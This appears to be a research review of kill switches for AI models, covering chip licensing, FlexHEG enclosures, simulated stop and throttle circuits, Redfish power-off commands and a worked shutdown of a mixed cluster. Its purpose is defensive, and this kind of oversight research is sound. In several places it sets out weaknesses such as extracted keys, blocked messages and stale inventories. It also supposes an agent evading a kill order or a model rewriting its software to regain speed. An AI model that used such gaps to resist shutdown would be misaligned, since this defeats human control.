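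The interlock's portability depends on where engineers put it. An H100 exchanges about three terabytes of data a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes with neighbouring chips and 128 gigabytes over the connection that leads to the wider network. *Technical Options* estimates that encrypting these three flows would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's own. Encryption would prevent unapproved machines from reading the data, and a processor that only had to stop the flow might need less power. An interlock farther from the chip would therefore need less computing power and be easier to fit to another make, but it would monitor and control less of what the chip does.

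One candidate is the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Data-centre companies can already replace it with another manufacturer's product, as Amazon does in some servers with Nvidia chips. If several operators installed the same modified controller, it might work with Nvidia, AMD and Google accelerators without any change to the chips. Blocking the controller would break up a replica spread over many servers. But the chips within a server are often connected directly to one another and to the server's main processor, so a replica that fitted inside a single server might keep running.

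FlexHEG could also go in the server's management controller. Some servers put this controller on a replaceable module with standard connections, so engineers could reuse one FlexHEG version on different server boards. However, the controller sits off the main data route, which makes it easier for an attacker to feed it false readings.

The enclosure is harder to standardise. Nvidia's B200 gives off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let it out without leaving an opening an attacker could use. An enclosure can surround anything from one chip to a whole data centre, and a larger one depends less on the details of the chip. But a larger enclosure contains more parts that might fail, and opening it for repairs weakens the protection. Spare chips inside could take over from broken ones. *Technical Options* expects spares to work better in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, where the chips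 connect through a central hub, than in Google's TPU networks, where the chips form a grid and one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest that guarantee processors should require regular firmware updates, such as every three months, and block the chip if an update does not arrive. This requirement would itself act as an expiring licence, but it would shut chips down very slowly unless the issuer had set a shorter interval beforehand.

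### Reusing the counters already on the chip

Existing accelerators measure much of what a licence might limit. According to Ansari, who draws on the RAND report, Nvidia's H100 tracks its arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, network traffic and power consumption. A manufacturer could add logic that stops the chip when one of these measurements reaches a licensed maximum.

Ansari considers this design the cheapest of the hardware options and the weakest against an attacker. Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so an attacker who controlled the firmware might be able to falsify the count. He would use the counters for domestic regulation, where operators cooperate, and favours enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

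The counters would also be difficult to standardise. Other manufacturers' chips may count different things or define an operation differently, so a limit chosen for the H100 might be of little use on a Trainium chip. *Technical Options* prefers measurements that are consistent across accelerators because they need less adaptation. Power consumption is probably the best candidate, since every chip uses electricity and an owner would have to alter the hardware to falsify the reading. An issuer could use it to estimate roughly how hard a chip is working, but not to identify the model it is running. A kill switch based on power readings would still need a separate way to stop the chip.

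### What chipmakers could share

The root of trust would be the easiest part to share. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs, to make a guarantee processor. A chipmaker could include this processor in its own design or put it on a separate chip, and outsiders could inspect the plans without seeing the rest of the accelerator. They also encourage companies to publish existing designs, such as the one for the processor that manages Nvidia's GPUs.

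If Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all used the same open design for the root of trust, one licence format and one method of attestation could work across their chips. But the root of trust only checks whether a licence is valid, so each company would still have to connect that check to something its accelerator could not work without. A weak connection would make the shared design useless, because a chip could correctly report that its licence had expired and keep working.

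The switch could also be built into high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor, which all leading accelerators use. There it would have direct access to the model's weights. *Technical Options* describes this memory as simpler and more transferable between accelerators than many other components. One memory manufacturer could supply the same switch to several chipmakers. However, current memory has little or no programmable computing ability, and the leading manufacturers are still trying to add it.

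CNAS wanted NIST, the US standards agency, to publish common technical standards and example designs. It expected chip companies to do most of the work, because only they can build a mechanism into their products, but thought outside laboratories could develop parts such as protective enclosures.

### How Ansari rates the mechanisms

Ansari, of the University of Chester, compared these proposals with other ways of controlling AI hardware. He reviewed policy and engineering literature from 2022 to 2026, combined overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms, and placed each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or production systems exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, while those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes. "Speculative" ones have no clear path to construction. Some mechanisms received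 different ratings for different versions. The ratings most relevant to a kill switch are these:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider suspends a customer | Currently deployable | Providers already do this |
| Remote licence checks using existing commercial security | Near-term | Some accelerators already have the basic features |
| Remote licence checks that can resist a nation state | Requires R&D | Existing features offer weak protection against physical attack |
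| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Strong physical security could take several years |
| Off-switches embedded in the chip | Requires R&D | Chips take years to design and replace |
| Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Many states would reject foreign control of their chips |
| Joint approval by several parties | Speculative | No prototype exists |

The ratings suggest that checking a licence is closer to practical use than making the check hard to evade. This may explain why Petrie thought firmware licensing possible within a year, while Ansari says that hardware-enforced licensing requires research. Petrie was describing a quick version, which he admitted was open to physical attack. Ansari reports that by April 2026 nobody had fabricated the embedded off-switch or FlexHEG and tested it against such attacks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*,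 which supports hardware controls and whose contributors include a member of the campaign group PauseAI, also concedes that mechanisms requiring hardware changes may not be ready to deploy.

Ansari made the ratings himself, without an expert panel. He relied on public sources and chose the more cautious rating when they disagreed, so confidential work at a chip company could be further ahead.

### Security for a few dozen chips

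Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid rules or fees would mostly look for flaws in software and firmware, which existing protections can largely address if manufacturers apply them properly. Well-funded groups outside government could also carry out selective physical attacks, such as reading secrets from a chip's electrical activity or causing errors in its licence check. Nation states have laboratories that can alter individual chips, but they would struggle to do this to thousands. Ansari regards tampering during design or manufacture as the more serious threat from states because it could affect an entire production run.

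He therefore argues that protection can be imperfect as long as it makes evasion more expensive than compliance for the first two groups and ensures that a state's tampering leaves evidence for inspectors. This makes sense for a treaty that limits the training of large models, which takes many thousands of chips and a long time. In an emergency, though, evidence that inspectors find a month later comes too late to stop the model.

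Stopping inference also requires protection against attacks on small numbers of chips. Petrie designed his blocks to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret project with a budget of about a billion dollars. But a replica of Claude runs on tens of chips or somewhat more. An attacker who defeated the switch on 200 chips would be far below Petrie's threshold but could still run several replicas. Making each chip expensive to unlock is therefore less useful against someone who needs only a few.

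### Replacing the chips already installed

CNAS estimates that developing a switch built into new chips would take 18 months to four years. Ansari adds about four years for the chips to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

*Technical Options* reaches a similar figure by a different method. It guesses that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading accelerator designs. It then adds the time that the previous generation of chips remains useful for developing the most advanced models after a new one appears, which is 2.7 to 3.9 years according to an analysis of Nvidia chips by Epoch AI, a research institute. The whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, or longer if companies bought new chips more slowly than they do now. If every leading manufacturer started work in January 2027, the process would end between late 2030 and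 late 2034.

Both estimates probably understate the time needed for a kill switch, because chips that are too slow to train an advanced model competitively can still run a finished one. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had the switch. After three years, the old chips would make up only an eighth of capacity, but all of them could still be working. If a replica needed 50 chips, one old site with 220,000 chips could run 4,400 replicas.

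A firmware update or a replacement network controller could cover some of these chips sooner, but both are weaker designs. For several years, an operator might therefore have strong switches on its new chips and weak ones on its old chips, where a thief could run the model.

### Chipmakers that do not take part

A common switch is easier to introduce while few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan dominates, followed by Samsung and Intel, so a small group of governments could in principle require every advanced accelerator to include one. Ansari estimates that this concentration could weaken by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one, as China and others build up their own production. Some experts describe China's manufacturing as generations behind in key areas, while others report that its chips are approaching the performance of recent Western ones. If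 work on the switch began in 2027 and took five and a half to eight years, it would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035, by which time other countries might already be making comparable chips without it.

Governments could also try to persuade manufacturers to take part. In a follow-up paper, CNAS (2024) proposed funding research publicly and exempting exported chips with approved security features from new restrictions. The exemption would give Nvidia and AMD a reason to cooperate, since they sell chips abroad. It may matter less to Google and Amazon, which mostly rent out their chips through their own clouds. A chipmaker in a country that rejected the scheme would have even less reason to join.

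Petrie and colleagues accept that some people will always find chips outside any such scheme. A state could resume making chips without the guarantee processor, and a criminal group could stockpile old accelerators or use consumer graphics cards. They therefore propose controlling where a model can run as well as which chips have a licence. A developer would train the model on FlexHEG chips, which would encrypt the weights before they left the enclosure. Only approved FlexHEG chips could decrypt them, so a thief who copied the files could not run the model on an ordinary accelerator.

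This would greatly reduce the need for every chipmaker to take part, because a developer would need the cooperation of only the manufacturers whose chips it used. For Claude these would include Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and their chips would have to recognise one another's attestation before sharing the weights. One manufacturer's insecure enclosure could expose the weights, however secure the others were. The arrangement also has to be in place before the weights get out. Open-weight models and any weights stolen in readable form are already unencrypted, and they will run on any suitable chip without a switch.

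## Prototypes and simulations of hardware switches

A paper design can only estimate a switch's size and speed. In 2026, two overlapping projects at Princeton University tested switches on a computer. One specified a stop circuit in enough detail for software to check its logic, and the other simulated circuits that slow down an Nvidia GPU. Their results suggest that the part of a kill switch inside the chip can be small and fast. Neither project tested a finished chip or solved the problem of delivering the command to the circuit.

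### A stop circuit in two small GPUs

In an undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) designed a stop circuit that sits inside a GPU and disables or throttles it when a trusted monitor outside the chip sends a valid message.

The message is 64 bytes long and uses a standard form of encryption that also lets the recipient detect forgery or alteration. The module looks for the message in the data that the GPU writes to memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor the running model can observe. It checks the message with a secret key stored on the chip. The module also keeps a replay counter, which has the same purpose as the serial numbers in Petrie's licences.

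Each valid message toggles the restriction, so one message turns it on and the next turns it off. This makes it easy to restart the chip, but in an emergency, an operator who is unsure whether a chip received the first message might send a new one. If the chip had already stopped, the new message would start it again. The operator could avoid this by resending the original message exactly, because a chip that had already acted on it would reject it as a replay, while a chip that had missed it would stop.

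Forzani wrote the module as a register-transfer-level description, the form engineers normally use to specify a digital circuit before manufacturing it. Forzani then added it to two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and confirmed that in both it accepted genuine messages, rejected replayed ones and switched the chip's state correctly.

The module would take up less than one part per million of a GPU's area, presumably that of a full-size commercial chip, since its share of a tiny chip would be much larger. On an H100, one part per million corresponds to roughly 80,000 transistors, or about two of Petrie's security blocks. Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds at one billion cycles a second. If the message took 50 milliseconds to cross the network, that would be more than 30,000 times as long as the check.

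The design is weaker at delivering the message. The module examines only what the GPU writes to memory, so the message has to enter the chip along with ordinary work. Forzani tried disguising it as normal text, presumably so that an adversary could not identify and block it, but found that both the disguised text and the work of decoding it can be distinguished from normal use. An adversary who recognised the message might be able to block it, and the circuit would then do nothing. Turning the design into an expiring licence would largely avoid this problem, because the chip's owner would want the messages to get through.

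### Slowing down a simulated A100

Forzani also worked with Haiyue Ma and two other Princeton engineers on a milder response, described in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They used a program that models a chip's timing cycle by cycle to simulate an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU introduced in 2020. The simulated chip ran the calculations that take up most of a language model's running time, in sizes taken from DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. The team restricted different parts of the chip's memory system to as little as an eighth of their normal capacity or speed and measured how much the calculations slowed.

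The effect depends on whether the model is reading a prompt or generating text. When it reads a prompt, it can process thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) together. The chip uses the same data many times, so it benefits from a large cache, the fast on-chip memory that holds recently used data. When the model generates text, it produces one token at a time for each user. The chip does little calculation for each piece of data it fetches, so it spends much of its time waiting for data to arrive from memory.

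Ma and colleagues chose four controls. Three act on the L2 cache, which all the chip's cores share. One shrinks the usable cache, another delays each request to it, and the third limits how often it sends data back. The fourth control limits access to shared memory, a smaller store inside each core. The table gives the results at the strongest setting tested, one eighth of the normal resource or eight times the normal delay.

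| Control | Speed lost when reading a prompt | Speed lost when generating text | Added flip-flops | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 cycles |
| Slower L2 response to each request | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | No figure given |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 cycles |
| Less access to shared memory | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 cycles |

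Together, the four controls would add 26,200 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. That is negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The team kept the added circuitry small by adapting mechanisms that chip designers already know. The cache control, for example, resembles one that Intel offers for sharing a processor's cache among programs.

Each control changes its setting in a single cycle, but the chip takes longer to settle at its new speed. Shrinking the cache is the slowest method because data in the closed-off part remains usable until other data replaces it. A delay of 80,000 cycles lasts about 57 microseconds at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second, though the paper converts it to about 50 milliseconds. Either delay would be short enough for an emergency. The paper gives no settling time for the control that delays each request, because its effect shows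 up mostly at the end of a calculation.

An operator would need at least two of these controls to slow a whole task reliably. Suppose an agent normally spends 12 minutes of an hour-long task reading and 48 minutes generating text, and that all its work slows by the amounts calculated in the table. The task would take about an hour and 50 minutes with only a smaller cache, and a little over four hours with only delayed cache requests. With both, it would take about five hours if the two effects did not interact.

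A server often reads prompts for some users while generating text for others. The simulation found that delaying requests works best when the chip processes few tokens together, and that the other controls work best when it processes many. The crossover was between 512 and 1,024 tokens. An operator would therefore have to know the chip's mix of work or apply several controls at once. Most pairs of controls slowed the chip by less than their separate effects would suggest, because one bottleneck hid the other, but a few pairs slowed it by more.

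The main advantage over a full shutdown is that other work suffers less. The team also ran six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics programs. They generally slowed down much less than the language model, although one of them also relied heavily on shared memory. This would help a university whose GPUs run many kinds of work more than it would help a site that only serves language models, because the controls slow harmless language models along with dangerous ones.

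Ma and colleagues argue that slowing a model gives people time to investigate, or forces whoever is running it to use a weaker one. But an 80% cut in speed, like RAND's throttled licence, would not stop an agent that did not need to work quickly.

The team also argues that a model could not regain much speed by rewriting its own software, because the programs they tested already adjust how they divide up their work, and the restricted part of the chip becomes the main bottleneck after a cut. The argument is reasonable, but the team did not test a model that was trying to get around the controls.

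### Applying the results to other accelerators

Forzani's two GPUs are much simpler than the chips that run Claude. TinyGPU is probably adam-maj's *tiny-gpu*, a minimal GPU published for learning how such chips work. VortexGPU is presumably based on Vortex, an open design that researchers can modify. Nobody outside Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon can modify those companies' designs.

Still, one module worked in both designs, which is some evidence that the message-checking part is portable. Every accelerator writes data to memory, so a TPU or a Trainium chip should also have a place to attach the module. Choosing that place may be harder on a large chip, where memory traffic takes many routes. The simulated A100, for example, has 40 banks of L2 cache, and a module monitoring one bank might miss a message that passed through another. Designers could add 40 modules, one per bank, and still use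 less than 40 parts per million of the chip's area. Each chipmaker would still have to connect the modules to its own chip's logic.

Ma and colleagues expect their results to apply to nearly all GPUs, including AMD's, because GPUs have similar memory systems. They note that newer Nvidia chips move data more efficiently but still through the same levels of memory. They acknowledge that the strength of each control, and which one works best, may vary between chips. All their throttling experiments used A100-like settings, so the claim about AMD's GPUs is a prediction.

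The prediction does not extend to TPUs. GPU hardware manages its cache automatically, and a program can run with less of it, only more slowly. TPUs and Trainium chips rely much more on on-chip memory in which the compiler assigns each piece of data a place in advance, so they may have no equivalent cache to shrink. If a control suddenly removed half of the planned memory, the program would probably fail or give wrong answers instead of slowing down smoothly. That might be acceptable in a kill switch, but it would make a poor throttle. Someone could also recompile the model to use the remaining memory.

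Cruder controls would probably be easier to transfer between accelerators. Every accelerator has clocks that set the pace of its circuits, and all the leading ones use high-bandwidth memory. In the simulation, slowing the clock of the A100's main memory to an eighth of its normal rate cut the speed of reading prompts by 60% and of generating text by 68%. Slowing the clock of the network that connects the parts of the chip cut these speeds by 87% and 59%. The team decided not to develop these controls further because they also slow other kinds of work, but that may be acceptable for a hardware-independent switch.

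Clock controls would also be easier to test. GPUs normally include circuits that adjust clock speeds to save power, so researchers could probably compare the effect of lower speeds on real Nvidia and AMD chips without designing new ones. The test would measure how much a model slows down on each chip, but it would not show that the control is safe from tampering, because software can change the existing clock settings.

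### Prototypes of licences and guarantee processors

There seems to be no public test of licensing firmware that can stop an AI accelerator. In May 2025, O'Gara and colleagues called research on hardware-based AI licensing "currently nascent", though some of the necessary technology was already on sale. Intel On Demand, for example, lets customers buy licences that unlock extra functions on a processor, but it does not stop the whole processor in an emergency.

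Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker, tried to fill this gap with a call for proposals worth $2 million to $10 million. Longview asked for prototypes of the licensing designs by Petrie and others, preferably ones that worked with current Nvidia hardware. It also wanted specialists to attack the security features that such designs depend on, including secure boot, which checks that a chip starts only with firmware its manufacturer has signed.

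A prototype of the FlexHEG guarantee processor seems to have existed. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog post on the future of hardware controls, reports a successful demonstration of an early version in November 2024. The post gives no test results, so the demonstration is weak evidence that a guarantee processor could stop an accelerator or resist an attack. Seven months later, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described FlexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules".

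According to the blog post, FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in the month of the demonstration, but none was still active when the post appeared. The post's explanation for the lack of progress is that secure hardware is expensive to develop and there is little commercial reason to adopt it. Longview thought that a dedicated organisation might produce working FlexHEGs within two to three years, with an initial grant of $2 million to $10 million.

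Engineers have built some related systems. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, worked with the start-up Mithril Security on a proof of concept for lending a model to customers without giving them the weights. It resembles the FlexHEG proposal to encrypt weights so that only approved hardware can use them, but it runs on secure areas of ordinary Intel processors, not on accelerators. Speakers at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, presented a tamper response that physically destroys a GPU. That could protect secrets on a stolen chip, but pausing a model this way would be very expensive because it would destroy the GPU.

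### From a simulated circuit to a data centre

The Princeton results do not show whether a chipmaker would manufacture the circuits. Engineers would have to fit them into a commercial layout, check that they do not interfere with the chip's normal operation, and test the finished chips at different temperatures and voltages. The circuits' small size should make this easier. However, Nvidia has publicly opposed built-in kill switches, arguing that they create single points of failure and violate basic principles of cybersecurity. Its opposition could delay the Princeton designs much longer than the engineering would.

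Resistance to physical attacks is also untested. Ma and colleagues assume that an adversary may have the chip but that nobody can alter its circuits. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), an earlier thesis, developed the shared-memory control and implemented it as a circuit description, which also cannot show how a real chip would respond to tampering.

Forzani's module has a further weakness because it stores a secret key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the keys stored on it. Forzani's encryption uses the same key to create and check messages, so a thief who extracted it could forge them. If all chips shared one key, the thief could shut down a competitor's data centre or restart chips that an operator had stopped. Giving each chip its own key would limit the damage, but the operator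 of a large site would then have to protect 220,000 keys and send each chip a different message. Protecting the keys would be much harder than sending the messages, which would total only about 14 megabytes. Petrie's security blocks hold only a public key, so a thief who extracted it could not use it to forge messages.

Finally, tests on single chips don't show how reliably a shutdown message would reach a whole fleet. Suppose the site's 220,000 chips run replicas of 50 chips each, and each chip independently has a 1% chance of missing the message. A replica normally needs all its chips, so it would keep running only if all 50 missed the message, and the first stop would almost certainly halt every replica. But about 2,200 chips would still be available, and serving software that automatically replaces dead replicas could combine them into about 44 new ones.

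Failures that affect many chips together are more dangerous. If an attacker blocked the network link to one hall, every chip in a replica might miss the message, and the replica would never stop. An operator could deal with the scattered chips by turning off automatic restarts before sending the message, but would need another way to reach the blocked hall.

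## Standards and product documents: controls data centres already have

If an operator's stop message cannot reach one hall of a data centre, the operator can still halt the machines there in other ways, from refusing users' requests to cutting the power. None of these requires a new chip, and most work in much the same way for any make of accelerator. The developer usually runs the software controls, while the owner of the servers or the building controls the power.

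### Requests, credentials and agent kill switches

The simplest step is to close the programming interface, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. The developer can close it for one model or for all of them, then send test requests to confirm that they fail. The developer has to do this on every cloud platform that offers the model. Internal use may continue after the interface closes. Requests already under way may also continue, which matters if an agent's task lasts for hours.

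Revoking credentials is more selective, since an operator can cut off one customer, employee or agent. An agent often has one credential for calling the model and others for tools such as email, code repositories or payment systems. Revoking the tool credentials can prevent harm even while the model keeps producing text.

How quickly revoking an agent's account cuts off its access depends on how each tool checks credentials. If a tool checks with a central server on every request, the agent loses access at its next request. To save time, many services instead accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the server, so a token with an hour left could keep working for an hour after the operator revokes the account. The operator can confirm that access has ended by trying the credential and searching the tools' logs for use after the revocation.

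Commercial agent kill switches automate much of this work, and TechTarget describes several types. A hard stop ends an agent's network connections and processes and revokes its keys. A quarantine suspends one session so that staff can fix the fault and resume. A circuit breaker acts automatically, for example when an agent exceeds a spending limit. TechTarget recommends running the switch outside the agent's own software and pushing orders to agents, which is faster than waiting for them to check in. It notes that these products follow no common design standard.

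TechTarget also suggests that agents enter a locked or limited mode when they lose contact with the control software. Like an expiring licence, this would halt lawful work whenever the control software failed.

MuleSoft claims that its kill order holds even if an agent tries to evade it, according to Axios. This is plausible for credentials the product manages, but an agent might have found a password the product does not cover. These switches also stop an agent's work without stopping the model, whose replicas keep serving other users.

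### Jobs and decryption keys

An operator can end the replicas themselves through the cluster scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. Kubernetes is one such scheduler, and Slurm is common on research clusters. The operator can end one replica, every copy of a model or every job on one chip family. Chipmakers and cloud companies supply plug-ins that report the number of accelerators on each machine to Kubernetes, so the same command can end a job on any of these accelerators. By default, Kubernetes signals a process to stop and kills it if it is still running after 30 seconds.

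Confirmation is less reliable if a server has lost contact with the scheduler, because Kubernetes can't tell whether the server's processes have ended. If an operator deletes a replica's record by force, Kubernetes could list no replicas while one is still running on the disconnected server.

Withholding decryption keys prevents a stopped replica from restarting. If the developer encrypts the stored weights, a server needs a key to load them. The key server can require attestation and release the key only to approved hardware running approved software. The developer can withhold the key for one model, site or machine, then check the key server's log to confirm that no releases followed. The key server can do this for every chip family, although it needs a different attestation check for each maker's hardware.

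Refusing a key doesn't stop a running replica, because the readable weights are already in the accelerators' memory. Cutting the power clears that memory, but a server could reload the weights when it restarts unless the key is also refused. The two controls therefore work best together, provided no server has saved the key or a readable copy of the weights to disk.

### Network ports, servers and rooms

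Network staff can disable the switch port that connects a server to the rest of the data centre, then check on the switch that the port is down and carrying no traffic. This cuts the server off from users, but a replica that fits inside a single server may keep computing. Servers often have a separate connection for the management controller, which staff should leave open because they may need it to power the machine off.

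Powering off a server through its management controller stops every accelerator inside, whatever the make. The controller runs on standby power, so it can report afterwards that the main machine is off, but this depends on the controller's network, password and firmware. Cloud customers can usually delete their virtual machines but must rely on the provider to power off the physical servers.

If the management controller does not respond, staff may be able to switch off the server's outlets in the rack. Large servers usually have several power supplies on separate circuits to keep running if one fails, so staff must switch off every outlet that feeds the machine. This also turns off the controller, so evidence that the server is off has to come from a power meter.

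Some data halls also have an emergency power-off button to protect staff and firefighters from live equipment. To stop the servers, it has to disconnect the backup batteries as well as the mains. The button needs no software on the servers, but using it may corrupt data, and recovery can take much longer than the shutdown.

The table compares the seven controls.

| Control | Who operates it | Smallest practical target | What it depends on | How to confirm the stop | Same across chip families? |
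|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the programming interface | Developer or cloud platform | One model on one platform | Every route to the model passing through a controlled entry point | Test requests fail | Yes, but staff must repeat it on each platform |
| Revoke credentials | Developer, customer or tool owner | One user, agent or session | Tools checking for revocation; short-lived tokens | The credential fails and logs show no later use | Yes |
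| End jobs in the scheduler | Cluster operator | One replica | Contact with every server; automatic restarts turned off | Each server reports that the process has ended | Mostly, through makers' plug-ins |
| Withhold decryption keys | Developer or key-server operator | One model or machine | Encrypted weights and no saved keys | The key log shows no new releases | The refusal is; attestation checks differ |
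| Isolate network ports | Data-centre network staff | One server | An accurate map of ports | The switch reports no traffic | Mostly; direct links between chips differ |
| Power off through the management controller | Server owner or cloud company | One server | A working controller and separate network | The controller reports that the server is off | Largely, if the server supports the command |
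| Cut rack or room power | Building or data-centre staff | One server's outlets, or a room | Disconnecting every supply, including batteries | A power meter reads zero | Yes |

### Redfish: one power-off command for many servers

Redfish is the main common standard for the server controls in the table. DMTF, an industry association for computer management standards, launched it in 2015 to replace older methods. Software sends ordinary web requests to a management controller, which can return information about the server or carry out a command. Because the standard defines the form of these requests, an operator can use much of the same script for servers from different manufacturers.

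DMTF updates the main specification separately from the files that describe each type of equipment. The specification reached version 1.23.1 in January 2026. DMTF's *Redfish Schema Bundle Readme* (2026) records release 2026.1 of the equipment descriptions, dated 2 April. That release includes version 1.28.0 of the server description.

DMTF's *ComputerSystem.v1_28_0* defines a Reset action that can also turn a server off, depending on the reset type the operator chooses. According to OpenBMC's *State management and external interfaces*, a design document for open-source controller firmware, the ForceOff type turns the machine off immediately, while GracefulShutdown first signals the operating system to shut down. Lenovo's *POST* warns that a server may respond to the graceful commands with a different action, or none, depending on how its operating system handles the power button. An operator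 who no longer trusts the software on a server should therefore use ForceOff.

A server can support the Reset action without supporting every type of reset. Lenovo lists ForceOff among the values its servers accept, but Huawei's *Resetting the System*, for its Ascend AI hardware, lists only GracefulRestart. The page describes an edge product, so other Huawei servers may accept other values. A script that sends ForceOff to Lenovo's servers would fail on this product, and sending GracefulRestart instead would start the machine again. Huawei also notes that a reset fails during an upgrade. Before an emergency, operators need to check which values each model accepts.

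Products can also lag behind the published standard. HPE's *Computersystem resource definitions of iLO 6 v1.69*, which documents one of the company's management controllers, uses version 1.18.0 of the server description, ten minor versions behind 1.28.0. The gap probably doesn't affect turning a server off, which is a long-established function, but newer functions may be missing.

Some of those newer functions would be unsuitable for a shutdown. The April 2026 release added Sleep and Hibernate as reset types, but a machine in either state is designed to resume its work, so it should not count as stopped. Redfish also has a setting that determines whether a server stays off, turns on or returns to its previous state when power returns. An operator who plans to cut rack power should first set the servers to stay off.

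Redfish covers more than servers. DMTF publishes guidance on using it with power-distribution equipment, and its equipment descriptions include network ports and individual power outlets. The December 2025 release also added certificates that a server can use to identify itself to a key server. One management program could therefore, in principle, operate several of the controls in the table, but each switch, power strip and server needs firmware that supports the relevant functions.

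### Standards for the accelerators

Turning off a whole server may be too crude if only one of its accelerators is running the dangerous job. The Open Compute Project (OCP), through which data-centre companies share hardware designs, has been developing common ways to manage accelerators. DMTF (2023) agreed that OCP could refer to or require DMTF's Redfish and SPDM standards in its own specifications.

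A board of GPUs often has its own controller, separate from the one that manages the whole server. *GPU Profiles for Hyperscale Use Cases*, by Sathappan, Ramachandran and Wu, describes how the two controllers communicate through Redfish. The three authors belong to an OCP group with members from AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The group has written a baseline profile, which lists the Redfish information that every GPU maker should provide to large data-centre companies. A testing tool checks whether a product complies.

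The profile covers 24 types of record, including those for processors, memory, network ports, sensors and firmware updates. Operators can use these records to find GPUs and check their condition, but they would need to check the off commands separately, because a common record format does not guarantee that every GPU accepts the same one. The group does not list Amazon as a member. Google is a member, but that does not mean its TPUs follow the profile, which concerns GPU boards, because Google also buys GPUs for its data centres.

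Beneath Redfish, the controller exchanges lower-level messages with each accelerator. An early version of the Open Compute Project's *OCP GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces* covers both Redfish and these messages. Google has published controller code that uses OCP's message format to request information from Nvidia GPUs, such as their power limits and positions in a rack. Although the format is shared, much of the content of these requests and replies is specific to Nvidia, including a field for the type of device at the other end of a GPU's NVLink connection.

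Shipped products also mix standard and vendor-specific features. Intel's *Redfish Data Model for Gaudi 3* describes the company's accelerators as standard Redfish processors and gives each a serial number, but adds Intel's own status fields. AMD's MI300X and MI325X boards have a removable management card, which uses an ASPEED controller chip according to ServeTheHome's *This is the AMD SMC for its Instinct UBB*. Supermicro's *Redfish 5.0* (2025) includes instructions for updating components on accelerator boards. An operator can therefore already manage several makes of accelerator through Redfish, though the available functions differ.

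The companies are still working on the common layer. Nvidia's programme for OCP's October summit lists a talk on changes to GPU management standards and another on three years of testing GPUs for compliance (Nvidia, 2026).

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) lets one component verify another's identity and obtain measurements of its firmware. An operator could use it to check a server before releasing a decryption key. It can't show that a machine is off, because a component without power can't respond.

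DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) reached version 1.4.0 in May 2025. ISO/IEC then adopted the SPDM documents as *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). Shipped products support older versions, and their support is less consistent. Nvidia (2025) documented version 1.1 for its network devices in December. AMD's list of functions for its Alveo accelerator cards includes SPDM attestation only for the MA35D, at version 1.1.0. OpenPRoT, an open-source root-of-trust project, requires at least version 1.2 in its specification, *SPDM*.

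An inspector checking a mixed cluster would therefore need software that supports several versions, each maker's certificates, and a list of approved firmware measurements. The OCP baseline does not solve this problem, because its 24 record types do not include ComponentIntegrity, the Redfish record that carries SPDM information.

### One order through a mixed cluster

Suppose a company runs one model on three chip families in its own data centre. Every server has eight accelerators, and each replica uses four servers. The company's inventory contains these machines:

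| Chip family | Replicas | Servers | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 160 | 1,280 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 640 |
| C | 10 | 40 | 320 |
| Total | 70 | 280 | 2,240 |

At noon, a manager orders a complete stop. Staff turn off automatic scaling and close the API on every platform. This stops new requests for all three families, but the 70 replicas are still working on earlier ones.

A minute later, staff revoke the agents' credentials and set the key server to stop releasing keys. Some tools accept existing tokens for up to 15 minutes, so an agent could keep using those tools until 12:16. Ending the replicas stops the agent sooner.

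At 12:02, staff set the number of replicas to zero in the scheduler. After the 30-second wait, servers running 68 replicas report that the processes have ended. The scheduler has lost contact with the eight servers running the other two replicas, both in family B. Those two may have stopped or still be working.

Staff then send ForceOff to all 280 management controllers. The controllers use a separate network, so the command also reaches the eight missing servers. The controllers show that all the servers in families A and B are off, along with 36 in family C. Another four servers in family C have firmware that does not support ForceOff, so staff cut the power to all the outlets feeding them and check the meters. The company can now account for all 70 replicas and all 280 servers.

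But another replica is still running. The company actually had 71 replicas on 284 servers. A month earlier, an engineer removed four family B servers from the scheduler to test new firmware, then started a replica on them by hand. The company had copied its inventory from the scheduler, so it omitted these servers. The shutdown commands went only to machines in the inventory, and closing the public interface had no effect on this replica because a test agent was calling it directly.

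Staff could find the extra replica by comparing the inventory with records that do not come from the scheduler. The management network might show 284 controllers instead of 280. If each replica had to request a decryption key when it started, the key server's log would contain a request from the test machines. Purchase records might list the test machines' serial numbers.

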